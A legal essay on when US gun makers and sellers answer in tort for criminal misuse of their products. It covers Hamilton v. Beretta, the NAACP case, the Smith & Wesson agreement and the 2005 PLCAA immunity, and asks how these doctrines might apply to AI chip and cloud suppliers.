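# Gun-maker liability for distribution and marketing as a model for AI chip and cloud suppliers

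## When a lawful seller answers for what others do with its goods

Gun-maker liability is the part of American tort law that determines when a company that lawfully makes and sells firearms must compensate the victims of people who misuse them. Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. State judges have made most of it, case by case, and legislatures can change it. Since the 1990s, shooting victims, cities and the government of Mexico have sued gun makers, usually without success. Their more durable arguments have been about which dealers the company supplied, on what terms, and how it advertised, rather than the mere fact that it sold guns.

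Companies that supply computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), or "compute suppliers", could face similar suits. Some sell accelerators, the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. Others, the cloud providers, keep the chips in their own data centres and rent out access to them over a network. The question is whether each ground for holding a gun maker liable for its distribution and marketing could also apply to a compute supplier, and why. Legal scholars have mostly written about the developers of AI models. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) mentioned chip manufacturers and cloud providers as companies that tort law might usefully govern, but left them to future work.

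### The elements of negligence

Most gun suits rest at least partly on negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. CALI's teaching exercise *Negligence Elements and Defenses* lists the elements law students usually learn: duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and damage. A plaintiff has to prove all five.

Suppose a gun shop sells ten identical pistols to a man who pays cash while his friend picks them out. The friend has a felony conviction and cannot lawfully buy a gun, so the man buys the pistols for him while claiming they are for himself, which is called a straw purchase. A month later the friend sells one of the pistols on the street, and its new owner shoots a shopkeeper during a robbery. The shopkeeper sues the gun shop.

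The first question is whether the gun shop owed a duty of care to a shopkeeper its staff had never met. If it did, it breached that duty if a careful gun shop would have refused the sale, and on these facts one surely would have. The breach must also be a factual, or "but-for", cause of the injury, so the claim fails if the robber would have found another gun that week anyway. Proximate cause requires the link between the wrong and the harm to be close enough to justify liability, and here that link runs through a straw purchaser, an illegal street sale and an armed robbery. The shopkeeper's bullet wound satisfies the final element, damage.

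If the shopkeeper sues the maker of the pistol instead, every element of the claim except damage is harder to prove. The maker lawfully sold the pistol to a distributor, which sold it to the shop, and nobody at the factory saw the two men at the counter.

A gun maker can foresee that criminals will get hold of some of its guns, but that alone does not settle whether it is liable. American courts disagree about where foreseeability belongs in the analysis. In New York, it does not create a duty; it only determines how far a duty extends once a court has found one on other grounds. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes Restatements, which are summaries of the law that courts often follow but need not. Its latest Restatement of tort law, the Third, moves foreseeability from duty to breach and replaces the language of proximate cause with "scope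 of liability" (Steenson 2023). The dispute is partly about who decides, because judges rule on duty and can end a case before trial by finding none, while breach normally goes to the jury. Gun makers have therefore fought hardest over duty.

### Why judges hesitate over the acts of strangers

In *Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), the leading case on careless gun distribution, the New York Court of Appeals repeated the traditional rule that a defendant "generally has no duty to control the conduct of third persons", even where it could, as a practical matter, have done so. The court reasoned that liability for what strangers do has no obvious stopping point, and that it seems unfair to make one person pay for another's acts.

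Courts make exceptions where a relationship puts the defendant in a good position to prevent the harm. An employer may be liable for what an employee does, and a parent for what a child does; a railway must protect its passengers. The relationship also limits how many people can sue. In an earlier New York case, the owner of a housing project had let the door locks fall into disrepair, and an attacker dragged a woman off the street into the building and assaulted her. Landlords must protect their tenants against foreseeable crime on the premises, so a tenant might well have had a claim. But the woman was a passer-by, and she lost because a duty to her would have been a duty to the millions of people who use the city's pavements.

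Judges also worry about ordinary trade. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), quotes a comment in the Third Restatement on shops that sell cars and firearms. Sellers can foresee that some buyers will drive badly or shoot someone, but the comment's drafters thought it "troublesome" to send juries every claim that a shop had failed to screen its customers. They wanted judges to review the public-policy implications of such claims first. As an example, they cited court rulings that car dealers have no duty to find out whether a customer has a valid driving licence.

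Plaintiffs reasonably reply that they object to the gun maker's own choices about whom to supply and how, not to its failure to restrain a robber. On that view, the rule about strangers does not apply. Courts have not agreed on an answer. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to let a third party's misuse break the chain of causation only where the defendant could not foresee it. But they add that some courts have shielded gun makers even from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because those courts thought such liability undesirable or too hard to administer.

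### From carelessness to intent

Negligence is one of several theories in the gun cases, and they differ mainly in what the defendant must have known or wanted.

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay for harm even if it was careful. Courts reserve this rule for a few activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and they typically refuse to impose it on the maker of a dangerous object once the object has left the maker's hands. Ramakrishnan objects to a general rule of strict liability for misuse, using the example of an AI model that teaches programming superbly. One complete novice learns enough from it to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. Few people would make the developer pay merely because its model taught well, and Ramakrishnan thinks virtually no court would.

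A defendant can be liable for ordinary negligence without having known anything about the eventual wrongdoer, if a reasonable company would have recognised the risk and guarded against it.

Negligent entrustment is narrower and applies to someone who supplies a thing to a particular person who the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. Handing car keys to a drunk friend is the textbook case, and courts have applied the doctrine to gun sales too. A plaintiff cannot easily meet this test by showing what someone else in the supply chain knew about the recipient. In one New York case about a BB gun, the court dismissed the claim against the manufacturer because whatever the dealer knew about the customer did not count as the manufacturer's knowledge.

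A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as safety or the use of a road. The complaint is based on the harmful condition rather than any single injury, and the plaintiff is usually a government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025), Chicago sued 22 gun manufacturers, 12 gun shops and 4 distributors in 1998, blaming them for extra costs to the city's police, fire department and public hospital. The required state of mind varies with the jurisdiction and the kind of nuisance. New York's criminal nuisance statute covers a person who "knowingly or recklessly" creates or maintains a condition that endangers many people, by conduct that is either unlawful or unreasonable in the circumstances. Recklessness means taking a risk one is aware of, and it falls between carelessness and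 intent.

Gun companies argue that a nuisance defendant should have control over the nuisance, and that they lose control of a gun when they sell it. New York's courts dismissed the state's nuisance suit against gun makers partly for that reason. But in *Williams v. Beemiller* in 2013, the New York Appellate Division refused to dismiss negligence and nuisance claims against a gun distributor, even though it quoted the same rule about third persons that had helped the makers in *Hamilton*. The theory's success can therefore vary by defendant even within one state.

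Aiding and abetting is at the top, and means knowingly and culpably helping another person commit a wrong, with the aim that it succeed. The Second Restatement states the civil version somewhat more widely. *Acting with AI* (2026) summarises it as making a person liable for any of three things: acting with others under a common design, giving substantial assistance or encouragement to another's breach of duty, or substantially assisting a harmful result while breaching a duty of one's own. The judges in *Hamilton* were ready to hold liable an accomplice such as a company that sold chemicals to a retailer, knowing that the retailer meant to turn them into illegal firecracker kits. The federal standard that now governs many gun suits requires more than knowledge. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling (2025), the helper must intend to bring the crime about.

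Plaintiffs therefore face a trade-off. A negligence claim requires the least proof of what the defendant knew or intended, but it is the most likely to fail for lack of a legal duty, because recognizing one could expose the largest number of ordinary sellers to liability. Proof of intent removes most of that concern, but it is rare because few companies want their customers to commit crimes.

### Selling, distributing and marketing

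People who say a gun maker "should be liable for a shooting" may be making any of several complaints, which the law treats very differently.

One complaint is that handguns are so dangerous that a company should pay for the harm that follows simply for putting them on the market, no matter who buys them or how carefully the company behaved. American courts have been very reluctant to accept this. A gun that fires when someone pulls the trigger has no defect, and as the New York Court of Appeals remarked of handguns, "if anything, the problem is that they work too well". A company could avoid such liability only by no longer selling a product that the legislature allows.

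In a negligent distribution claim, the plaintiff accepts that the maker may sell guns but argues that it failed to take reasonable care over who got them. The remedies plaintiffs have proposed are therefore modest, such as requiring makers to supply only dealers with a real shop and stock, train sales staff to recognise straw purchasers, or forbid bulk sales to a single customer. Some lawful dealers would still lose their business under such measures, which is one reason judges have wanted evidence that the measures would work.

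Wrongful marketing means promoting a lawful product in a way that encourages its unlawful or dangerous use, even if the seller distributed it properly. After the Sandy Hook school massacre, the Connecticut Supreme Court rejected the families' negligent entrustment claim because, Stanford Law School explains, the killer's mother had acquired the rifle several years before the shooting. But the court let their advertising claim proceed. Justice Richard Palmer, quoted in Education Week (2019), described the allegation as promoting the rifle to civilians for "offensive, military style combat missions" against their perceived enemies, a use that would be illegal with any weapon.

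The terms lawyers use blur the distinction between marketing and distribution claims. The plaintiffs in *Hamilton* called their claim "negligent marketing", but hardly any of it was about advertising. They alleged that makers had supplied an underground market by distributing guns carelessly, which is negligent distribution. Design claims are separate from both. New Orleans sued on the theory that makers should have built guns that only the registered owner could fire, while Chicago's suit was about trafficking and marketing.

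These labels have mattered more since 2005, when Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (PLCAA). The act bars most suits over criminal misuse of guns but allows some claims about how a company sold or marketed them.

### Two supply chains

Both guns and accelerators pass through several companies before anyone can do harm with them. In outline the chains look like this:

| Position | Guns | AI compute |
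|---|---|---|
| Origin | Gun maker | Chip designer |
| Intermediate company | Wholesale distributor | Server maker |
| Supplier to the customer | Retail dealer | Reseller or cloud provider |
| Customer | First retail buyer | AI developer |
| Possible wrongdoer at the end | Criminal | User of the AI system |

Gun makers, distributors and dealers each need a federal licence, and a dealer must start a background check before selling to a member of the public. Every gun carries a serial number. When police recover a gun after a crime, the federal firearms bureau can trace it from the maker to the distributor to the dealer to the first retail buyer. The records usually stop there, but the gun may later change hands lawfully several times or be stolen in a burglary. The husband of one of the original plaintiffs in *Hamilton* was killed with a Smith & Wesson revolver that its lawful owner had reported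 missing after a burglary two weeks earlier.

The compute chain starts with a designer such as Nvidia, which normally pays another company to fabricate its chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes this part of the chain as extremely concentrated, with a few firms dominating design, fabrication and the most advanced lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon. Server makers then build the chips into complete machines. Some machines go to resellers, and others go to cloud providers, which keep them. A developer of advanced models often needs thousands of these chips working together in one data centre, and several leading developers work closely with a particular cloud provider, such as Amazon or Microsoft.

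The rows of the table do not match perfectly. A single company can occupy several positions in the compute chain, as Google does by designing accelerators, renting them out and developing its own models. A reseller gives up the hardware permanently, as a gun dealer does, while a cloud provider keeps the hardware it rents out. The chips also go no further than the developer or its cloud provider. The user at the end of the chain gets access to a model, or a copy of one, and does not need to own an accelerator.

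The wrongdoer may also appear before the last row. A user might commit a crime with a lawfully trained model, but the developer might also be a buyer who is legally barred from having the chips and got them through a front company or a chain of resellers. The second case is diversion, in which a lawfully sold product reaches a forbidden buyer or use. A straw purchase at a gun counter is a small example of it.

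## Hamilton v. Beretta: do gun makers owe a duty of careful distribution?

### The Brooklyn trial

The suit that became *Hamilton v. Beretta* started in January 1995, when relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 gun makers in federal court in Brooklyn. Judge Jack Weinstein dismissed their product-liability and fraud claims but let them argue that the makers had distributed guns carelessly. By the time a jury heard the case in early 1999, under the name *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek*, it concerned seven shootings and 25 makers.

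Six of the victims had died. The seventh, Stephen Fox, was sixteen when a friend shot him in Queens, leaving him with a bullet in his brain and a severe permanent disability. Fox testified that about six weeks earlier he had seen the friend buy a small black handgun out of the trunk of a car, as Weinstein recounted in *Hamilton v. Accu-Tek* (1999). Other evidence suggested that the seller had said it came from "the south". Police found a .25 calibre cartridge case but not the gun. They recovered only one of the seven guns at issue in the lawsuit.

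The plaintiffs tried to show that gun makers knew how criminals got guns and could have done something about it. A biostatistician who had analysed federal trace records testified that 85 to 90% of New York's crime guns came from other states, and about 43% from the south-east, where guns were easier to buy. Robert Hass, who had been a Smith & Wesson executive for eleven years, said that makers could rewrite their contracts to cut off shops that repeatedly sold guns later traced to crime, just as they already cut off shops that broke their pricing rules.

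The jurors asked to see the distribution agreements. They cleared the makers whose agreements barred sales to dealers without a walk-in place of business, and found 15 of the 25 makers negligent. The ten they cleared included Sturm Ruger, which since 1985 had let its distributors sell only to dealers who kept guns in stock. The jurors found that nine of the 15 had proximately caused at least one of the shootings, but they awarded damages only to Fox and his mother. Freddie Hamilton, for whom the case is named and whose seventeen-year-old son had died, received no damages.

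Ordinarily Fox would have had to prove which company made the gun. But in 1989 New York's highest court had adopted an exception, market-share liability, for DES, a drug that injured the children of women who took it in pregnancy. The injuries appeared so many years later that families could not tell whose pills had caused them. Each manufacturer therefore paid a fraction of the damages equal to its share of the market.

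Weinstein adapted this rule for guns. If the evidence identified the maker, that company would owe all the damages. If it identified only the type of gun, each negligent maker of that type would owe a portion equal to its share of the market for that type. If it identified neither, each negligent maker would owe a portion equal to its share of the whole handgun market. Makers outside the lawsuit still counted in the calculation, so the plaintiff would not recover their portion.

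The jury put Fox's damages at $3.95 million and his mother's at $50,000. It held three makers liable, and Weinstein entered judgment for these sums:

| Maker | Market share | To Stephen Fox | To Gail Fox | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Arms | 0.23% | $9,085 | $115 | $9,200 |
| Beretta U.S.A. | 6.03% | $238,185 | $3,015 | $241,200 |
| Taurus | 6.80% | $268,600 | $3,400 | $272,000 |

Together the three companies owed $522,400, about 13% of the damages. The makers' ballistics expert had named five companies that might have made the gun, and Taurus, which owed the most, was not one of them.

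### Why New York's highest court found no duty

The three makers appealed. Because the existence of a duty was a matter of New York law, the federal appeals court asked the state's highest court whether gun makers owed these plaintiffs reasonable care in marketing and distribution, and whether a court could divide liability by market share. In April 2001 the New York Court of Appeals unanimously answered no to both questions.

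The judges started from the rule about strangers and its exceptions. Weinstein had thought gun makers fitted the exceptions in two ways. A maker is unusually able to detect and guard against its product's dangers, which in his view put it in a protective relationship with the people its guns might foreseeably injure. It also deals continuously with its distributors and can set terms for them.

The high court rejected both arguments. Gun makers had no relationship with Fox, or with the boy who shot him, that put them in the best position to prevent the harm. At least a distributor and a retailer stood between the makers and the boy.

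The high court also worried about the number of possible plaintiffs. There were 7,402 handgun murders in the United States in 1998 alone, and many more people survived being shot. Weinstein had not shared this worry, because under a negligence rule a maker can avoid liability by taking care. The high court thought so broad a duty needed stronger evidence that the makers were a direct link in the causal chain and could realistically have prevented the shootings.

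That evidence was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Nobody knew how Fox's gun got from a factory to the trunk of that car, so the plaintiffs could not show that it had passed through a dealer whom stricter terms would have stopped. Weinstein had relied on general testimony that most crime guns came from retail sales rather than theft. The high court objected that the plaintiffs had not shown how much carelessly distributed guns added to the danger from other guns in society. It also noted that Weinstein had put the added risk at 33% and then awarded damages as if it were 100%. If he had reduced the award to match, the three makers would have owed roughly $172,000.

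The court also weighed the harm to responsible dealers that makers would have stopped supplying under the plaintiffs' proposals. The plaintiffs had produced no statistics linking particular classes of dealer to crime guns, so the court could not tell how much the public would benefit. The judges were wary of adding a new duty to the existing federal rules while the country was still debating illegal gun sales.

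Without a duty there was no liability to divide, but the Court of Appeals addressed market shares anyway because the theory had been so important at the trial. DES pills were identical, and every company that sold them created the same risk. Guns differ, and investigators can often identify the maker. The gun makers had also behaved differently, so one with a large market share might have been careful and one with a small share reckless. Weinstein had answered that the jury had already removed the careful makers and that any remaining differences were accidental. This seems too quick, because the jury found each of the fifteen negligent but did not find that they had been equally negligent or that the same proportion of their guns reached criminals.

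### If the maker knows about the distributor

The court left room for a narrower claim. It wrote that negligent entrustment "might well support" a duty not to supply distributors that a gun maker knows, or has reason to know, are consistently making substantial sales into the trafficking market. The plaintiffs had instead challenged broad categories of sales across the industry, and they had no evidence about particular distributors.

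The judges knew that such evidence might turn up. In a footnote they cited a federal report on crime guns traced to current dealers in 1998. Just 1,020 of about 83,200 licensed dealers and pawnbrokers, or 1.2%, accounted for more than 57% of those guns. A shop that sells many guns or is often burgled will have more of them traced, so the figures don't show that the 1,020 were corrupt. But the federal firearms bureau was investigating, and the court said that if a core group of corrupt dealers emerged, this "might alter the duty equation".

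The court rejected the view of the plaintiffs' experts that makers could find these dealers themselves because the bureau contacts the maker when it traces a gun. The bureau did not tell makers why it was tracing a gun or which shop had sold it. Even the plaintiffs' law enforcement experts agreed that companies should not investigate trafficking on their own, because they might disrupt a criminal investigation or endanger undercover officers. The case for a duty therefore depended heavily on what a maker could learn about its customers without conducting such an investigation.

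### The cities and the NAACP

Dozens of cities had meanwhile sued the industry, starting with New Orleans in October 1998. Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, an account critical of the gun industry, links these suits to the litigation that led the largest tobacco companies to settle with 46 states that November. A city could sue over the cost of gun violence to its own budget, or ask a judge to order changes in how companies sold guns, without building its case around one victim and one missing pistol.

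Government suits against gun companies had mixed results. In 2000, a Massachusetts court refused to dismiss Boston's suit, which alleged that the companies had created and maintained an illegal secondary market, according to a later opinion on the case-law site Casemine. New York State's nuisance suit failed, but in April 2004 Weinstein refused to dismiss a similar suit by New York City, the law firm Schlam Stone (2004) reported. Industry lobbyists were more successful with legislatures. Smoking Gun found that thirteen states had barred cities from bringing such claims by 2000, and Congress passed the PLCAA in 2005.

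A nuisance suit produced much of the evidence that *Hamilton* had lacked. The NAACP, the civil rights organisation, sued the main manufacturers, importers and distributors of handguns, and Weinstein tried the case over six weeks in 2003. In pre-trial discovery, its experts got access to large parts of the federal trace database. Weinstein found in *National Ass'n for the Advancement of Colored People v. Acusport, Inc* (2003) that the companies had created a public nuisance, and that they could have used the trace information available to them, together with what they already knew, to substantially reduce sales to "bad apple" dealers.

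He cited Virginia as an example of what sales limits could do. The state had been a major source of New York's illegal handguns until it restricted multiple sales to one customer, which cut off most of the supply almost immediately. He thought the industry could have imposed the same limit by contract.

Weinstein still dismissed the case. Under New York law, a private party suing over a public nuisance must have suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else, and the NAACP had shown only that its members suffered more of the same harm. Weinstein had also used an advisory jury, whose verdict did not bind him. It rejected the claims against 45 companies and reached no conclusion on the other 23, according to Reason's *Shot Down*.

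### Smith & Wesson's agreement

Smith & Wesson was among the makers the *Hamilton* jury cleared, but by early 2000 it faced more than 30 other lawsuits. The federal government was also threatening to support a class action by some 3,200 public housing authorities. On March 17 the company agreed to change how it designed and sold its guns, and in return the government parties promised to drop their suits and not bring similar ones.

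*Agreement Between Smith & Wesson and the Departments of the Treasury*, a summary from the federal housing department (HUD), lists terms much like those the *Hamilton* plaintiffs had wanted. Smith & Wesson would sell only through authorised distributors and dealers, whose staff would have to pass an exam on straw purchasers and signs of trafficking. A customer buying several handguns could take only one home that day and would have to wait 14 days for the rest. Dealers would report trace requests to the manufacturer. If a disproportionate number of crime guns were traced to a dealer within three years of sale, the manufacturer would have to act, if necessary by ending sales to that dealer. A five-member commission would oversee these terms, and the agreement was to be enforceable as a court order.

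NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, called the deal "a futile act of craven self-interest" in *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000). Gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson, and Smoking Gun cites a report that the company's sales fell by nearly 40% the following year. In 2001 its British parent sold it for $15 million, having paid more than $100 million for it in 1987. Glock had briefly considered a similar agreement but backed out, and no other maker signed. The Bush administration abandoned the Smith & Wesson agreement, and nobody ever enforced it.

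Some gun-control advocates had never thought much of the Smith & Wesson agreement. The Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson "Clarification" of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000) pointed to the company's own statement that the terms mostly codified what it already did. The company also said that dealers would have to follow them only when selling Smith & Wesson guns. If that is right, the boycott punished the company for promising rather little. The boycott also suggests why makers might not tighten their standards voluntarily, because one company would bear the customers' anger while its competitors kept selling on the old terms. A legal duty on every maker would at least have spread that anger across the industry.

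### Was the court right?

The most serious criticism is that the judges decided questions that belonged to the jury by treating them as questions of duty. The jury had already found that careless distribution proximately caused Fox's injury. The high court then considered whether better distribution would have prevented the injury, found little evidence that it would have, and concluded that no duty existed. When the case returned to the federal appeals court, the plaintiffs argued that the high court should not have considered causation when deciding duty.

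Cardamone (2001), writing for the federal court in *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp*, rejected this. He explained that when New York judges decide whether a defendant owed a duty, they consider, among other things, whether it had any real opportunity to prevent the harm. This is hard to fault as a statement of New York law, but it means that a plaintiff may need fairly good evidence of causation just to keep a favourable verdict, even though the jury has already considered the point.

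The worry about limitless liability is less convincing. Motorists owe a duty of care to everyone they might run over, however many people that is. Gun makers differ because a criminal comes between them and the victim, but that is an argument about remoteness, not the number of potential victims. The 1999 jury also distinguished makers that restricted their dealers from makers that did not, which supports Weinstein's view that a careful company could protect itself.

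On the evidence, the high court had the better argument in 2001, but its position weakened afterwards. It had supported its point about causation with an article co-written by Anthony Sebok, a law professor. Two years later, in *A Recent Ruling By Judge Weinstein Suggests that In the Future, Lawsuits*, Sebok (2003) called the data from the NAACP case "damning". He read the data as showing that a handful of retailers supplied a disproportionate share of crime guns and that the industry had done virtually nothing about those retailers.

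Smith & Wesson's agreement casts doubt on another of the court's premises, that makers had no way to learn which shops sold the traced guns. A maker could have required dealers to report trace requests, as Smith & Wesson had agreed to do. Such reports would not have shown that a dealer was corrupt, but a maker that received dozens about one shop would have found it harder to say it had no reason to know.

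Sebok also took seriously the objection that private lawsuits are an undemocratic way to regulate guns. Voters do not choose the plaintiffs and cannot remove a federal judge, and Weinstein refused to consider the NAACP's request for a new agency to oversee the industry. Sebok thought the objection was weaker where legislatures had failed to adopt even simple rules against illegal sales. But legislatures had considered the subject repeatedly, and some had deliberately protected the industry.

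The later evidence did not help Stephen Fox. In August 2001, the federal appeals court refused his lawyers' requests for more time to gather evidence and for a new trial. Cardamone reasoned that they could have based the original case on a theory of duty that New York courts already accepted. Because they had chosen to sue over the practices of a whole industry instead, they could not start again with a different theory. The court threw out the $522,400 judgment and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case.

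## The 2005 federal immunity for gun makers and its exceptions

By 2005 gun makers had defeated most of the suits against them, but New York City's nuisance case and a few others were still pending. Congress then passed the PLCAA, which President George W. Bush signed that October. The act left open whether a maker owes the public a duty to distribute its guns carefully, which was the question in *Hamilton*. But even in a state whose judges recognise that duty, federal law now blocks a claim for breaching it unless the claim fits one of six exceptions.

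### What the act bars

The act bars any "qualified civil liability action" in federal or state court. The term means a suit against a manufacturer or seller of a "qualified product", or against one of their trade associations, over harm from someone's criminal or unlawful misuse of that product. It covers suits by governments as well as individual victims, and requests for court orders as well as money. The act can therefore bar a city's nuisance suit as well as a claim for damages like Stephen Fox's. Congress also told courts to dismiss any such suit already pending.

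A qualified product is a firearm, ammunition, or a component of either, that has travelled in interstate or foreign commerce. The act protects gun manufacturers, importers and dealers only if they hold the federal licence their business requires, so it does not cover someone who sells pistols from a car without a licence.

Everytown Law's *Firearms Litigation* (2026), a manual for lawyers who sue gun companies, describes how courts usually apply the immunity. The judge asks whether the suit meets the law's definition of a barred suit, which courts have read broadly, and if it does, whether an exception applies. Companies typically claim immunity in a motion to dismiss, before the plaintiff has had access to their records. The NAACP's experts got their trace data through pre-trial discovery, and a plaintiff in a distribution case who needs a company's files to show what it knew may lose before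 seeing them.

### The case for the act and the case against it

In the act's findings, Congress declared that holding "an entire industry" liable for harm "solely caused by others" is an abuse of the legal system. By the Congressional Research Service's reading, four of the statute's seven purposes reflect the same concern, that lawsuits would make it hard to stay in business making or importing guns. Supporters argued that legal costs would raise prices and that a single successful suit might destroy the industry, leaving citizens without guns for hunting or self-defence. Another purpose is to protect the separation of powers, which echoes the objection Sebok took seriously, that lawsuits are an undemocratic way to regulate guns.

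Senator Dianne Feinstein, an opponent, answered that companies are generally liable for their own negligence even when someone else is also to blame. She called the bill a blanket immunity that "no other industry in America has today". This was slightly exaggerated, since even Everytown Law says that few other industries have such protections. Legislators have since proposed liability shields for AI companies. Senator Jack Reed disputed that there was a crisis, saying that 57 of some 10 million tort suits filed between 1993 and 2003 had involved the gun industry. Opponents added that most gun companies were privately owned, so nobody could check what the suits had cost them.

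Reed's figure shows that the suits were rare, but they could still harm the industry, because one suit by a city could seek to change how dozens of companies sold guns. Feinstein's objection is harder to answer, because when a dealer sells to an obvious straw purchaser, the eventual shooter has not "solely" caused the harm in any ordinary sense. But the word "solely" appears in the act's findings and purposes, not in its definition of the suits it bars, so a company can share the blame for a shooting and still be immune.

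Earlier versions of the bill included an amendment by Senator Carl Levin that would have narrowed the immunity by letting suits continue where a company's recklessness or gross negligence was a proximate cause of death or injury. The final version left it out. The bill's sponsor, Senator Larry Craig, nevertheless insisted that the bill was "not a gun industry immunity bill".

The act may have had some of the economic effect its supporters wanted. A 2024 study by Mark Gius, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that it increased the production and sale of handguns but had little effect on rifles and shotguns.

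### The six exceptions

| Exception | What a plaintiff can still sue over |
|---|---|
| Criminal transfer | Harm from a crime, if the defendant has a conviction for supplying the gun knowing that someone would use it in a serious crime |
| Negligent entrustment and negligence per se | A seller's supply of a gun to a person it should have known was likely to misuse it, or a seller's breach of a safety law that courts treat as automatic proof of carelessness |
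| Predicate exception | Harm proximately caused by a company's knowing violation of a statute on selling or marketing guns |
| Contract and warranty | A broken promise connected with the purchase of the product |
| Product defect | Death, injury or property damage from a faulty design or a manufacturing flaw |
| Federal enforcement | Violations of federal gun laws, in cases that the Attorney General brings |

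Several of these exceptions do little for crime victims. The contract exception is mainly for dissatisfied customers, and only the government can use the last one. The defect exception could help more, but if the gun fired because somebody deliberately committed a crime, the law treats that act as the sole proximate cause of the injury. A family can use this exception to sue over a pistol that goes off when dropped, but not to argue that a murderer's pistol should have had a lock that only its owner could open, which was the theory behind the New Orleans suit.

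Negligent entrustment claims have succeeded against gun shops. In 2012 a mother in Missouri phoned Odessa Gun & Pawn and begged the manager not to sell a gun to her severely mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter one anyway, and she killed her father with it. Everytown Law reports that the mother won on her entrustment claim in the Missouri Supreme Court.

The negligent entrustment exception is harder to use against a gun maker because it applies to a "seller", which the act defines as an importer, a dealer or a seller of ammunition. On its face, that definition leaves out a company that only manufactures guns. In *Hamilton*, New York's highest court suggested that negligent entrustment might support a duty on makers that knowingly supplied bad distributors. Four years later, Congress preserved the doctrine for suits against sellers and did not mention manufacturers. Suits over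 a maker's distribution or advertising therefore tend to depend on the predicate exception.

### A knowing violation of a gun-sales law

The predicate exception is named for the underlying, or predicate, violation that the plaintiff must show. It permits a suit if a manufacturer or seller "knowingly violated a State or Federal statute" that was "applicable to the sale or marketing of the product" and the violation proximately caused the injury the plaintiff is suing over.

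The exception lifts the act's immunity, but the plaintiff still needs a claim under some other law. Everytown Law's *Predicate Exception*, a chapter of the same manual, illustrates this with a suit against the retailer Gander Mountain. On Christmas Eve 2012 a convicted felon ambushed four firefighters with a rifle obtained through a straw purchase. The plaintiffs sued for negligence, an ordinary state-law claim, and alleged that the shop had falsified federal sales records. Victims cannot sue under the federal record-keeping rules, which the government enforces, but the alleged violation was enough to let the negligence claim proceed despite the act.

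The word "knowingly" makes this exception much narrower than the negligence theory in *Hamilton*. A maker that never thinks about where its guns go may be careless, even reckless, without knowingly breaking any law. In criminal law, the word usually requires knowledge of the facts that make the conduct illegal, not knowledge of the statute. A clerk who knows that a customer is buying a gun for a friend can therefore commit a knowing violation without knowing the rule.

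Congress added two examples to the text. One is falsifying or omitting a required record, or helping someone lie about a fact that affects whether the sale is lawful. The other is helping to sell a gun while "knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe" that the real buyer is legally barred from having one. The second is a little more generous to plaintiffs, because it also covers a company that ignored clear signs of an illegal sale. Still, both examples concern particular sales rather than a manufacturer's general policies.

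The violation must be a proximate cause of the injury. If a shop falsified the record for one pistol and a robber used a different one, the robber's victim could not rely on the false entry. The predicate exception is more favorable to plaintiffs on this point than the defect exception, because it does not automatically treat the shooter's crime as the sole proximate cause.

### What makes a statute "applicable"

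Most of the early argument was about the words "applicable to". If they mean "capable of being applied to", almost any general law qualifies, and a plaintiff can escape the immunity by finding a statute against unreasonable behaviour. If they mean "specifically about guns", the exception is narrow, but Congress did not use that wording, though it easily could have.

In *City of New York v. Beretta*, the city read the predicate exception broadly. It alleged that makers, distributors and retailers knew their guns were reaching the illegal market and chose not to adopt safeguards. The city claimed that this violated the state's criminal nuisance statute, which does not mention guns and which no court had applied to gun suppliers for similar conduct. The gun companies argued that the exception should cover only laws that expressly regulate their industry.

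In 2008 the federal appeals court for New York rejected both readings. It held that the exception covers statutes that expressly regulate firearms, statutes courts have applied to gun sales and marketing, and statutes that "clearly can be said to implicate the purchase and sale of firearms". The court found that the nuisance statute fit none of these categories, so the city lost.

This test kept the exception from undoing the whole act, but whether a statute "clearly" implicates gun sales is a matter of opinion. The test also favours old precedents, since a general statute qualifies if a court has already applied it to gun sellers, while one that nobody had used against them before 2005 is much less likely to qualify.

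The federal appeals court for the western states reached a similar result in *Ileto v. Glock* in 2009. Victims of a mass shooting had sued several gun companies for negligence and nuisance. Most states leave those doctrines to their judges, but California has written them into its civil code, so the plaintiffs could argue that the companies had violated a statute. The court concluded that Congress had clearly meant to displace ordinary tort claims, whether or not a state had codified them. Members of Congress had named this lawsuit during the debates as one that the bill would stop.

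The two decisions still left room for some suits under the exception. General laws on selling and advertising goods are neither gun laws nor codified negligence, and the Sandy Hook families later used Connecticut's consumer-protection law as their predicate. Several states have also written new statutes to fit the exception.

Other courts have read the exception more broadly. In 2007, an Indiana appeals court accepted a nuisance statute as the predicate for a suit by the city of Gary. In a case about a shooting in Louisville, the Jefferson Circuit Court's *Opinion and Order* (2025) accepted a Kentucky law that lets the family of someone killed with a deadly weapon sue anyone "aiding or promoting" the killing. The judge thought a narrower reading would leave almost no cases within the exception. That seems overstated, because straw-purchase cases would survive even the narrowest reading.

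### The Badger Guns verdict

Such a case went to trial in Milwaukee in 2015. In 2009 Julius Burton, who was eighteen, went to a shop called Badger Guns with an older acquaintance, Jacob Collins. Federal law forbids licensed dealers to sell handguns to anyone under 21, so Collins bought the pistol and Burton paid him $40 for doing so. About a month later two police officers, Bryan Norberg and Graham Kunisch, stopped Burton in the street, and he shot them both. Both survived with serious injuries, and Kunisch lost an eye.

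The officers sued the shop, arguing that its clerk should have realized Collins was buying the gun for the other man. The two men had been at the shop together, and Collins had at first marked on the federal form that he was not the actual buyer. The shop's lawyers replied that the pair had tricked the clerk. The jury awarded the officers nearly $6 million.

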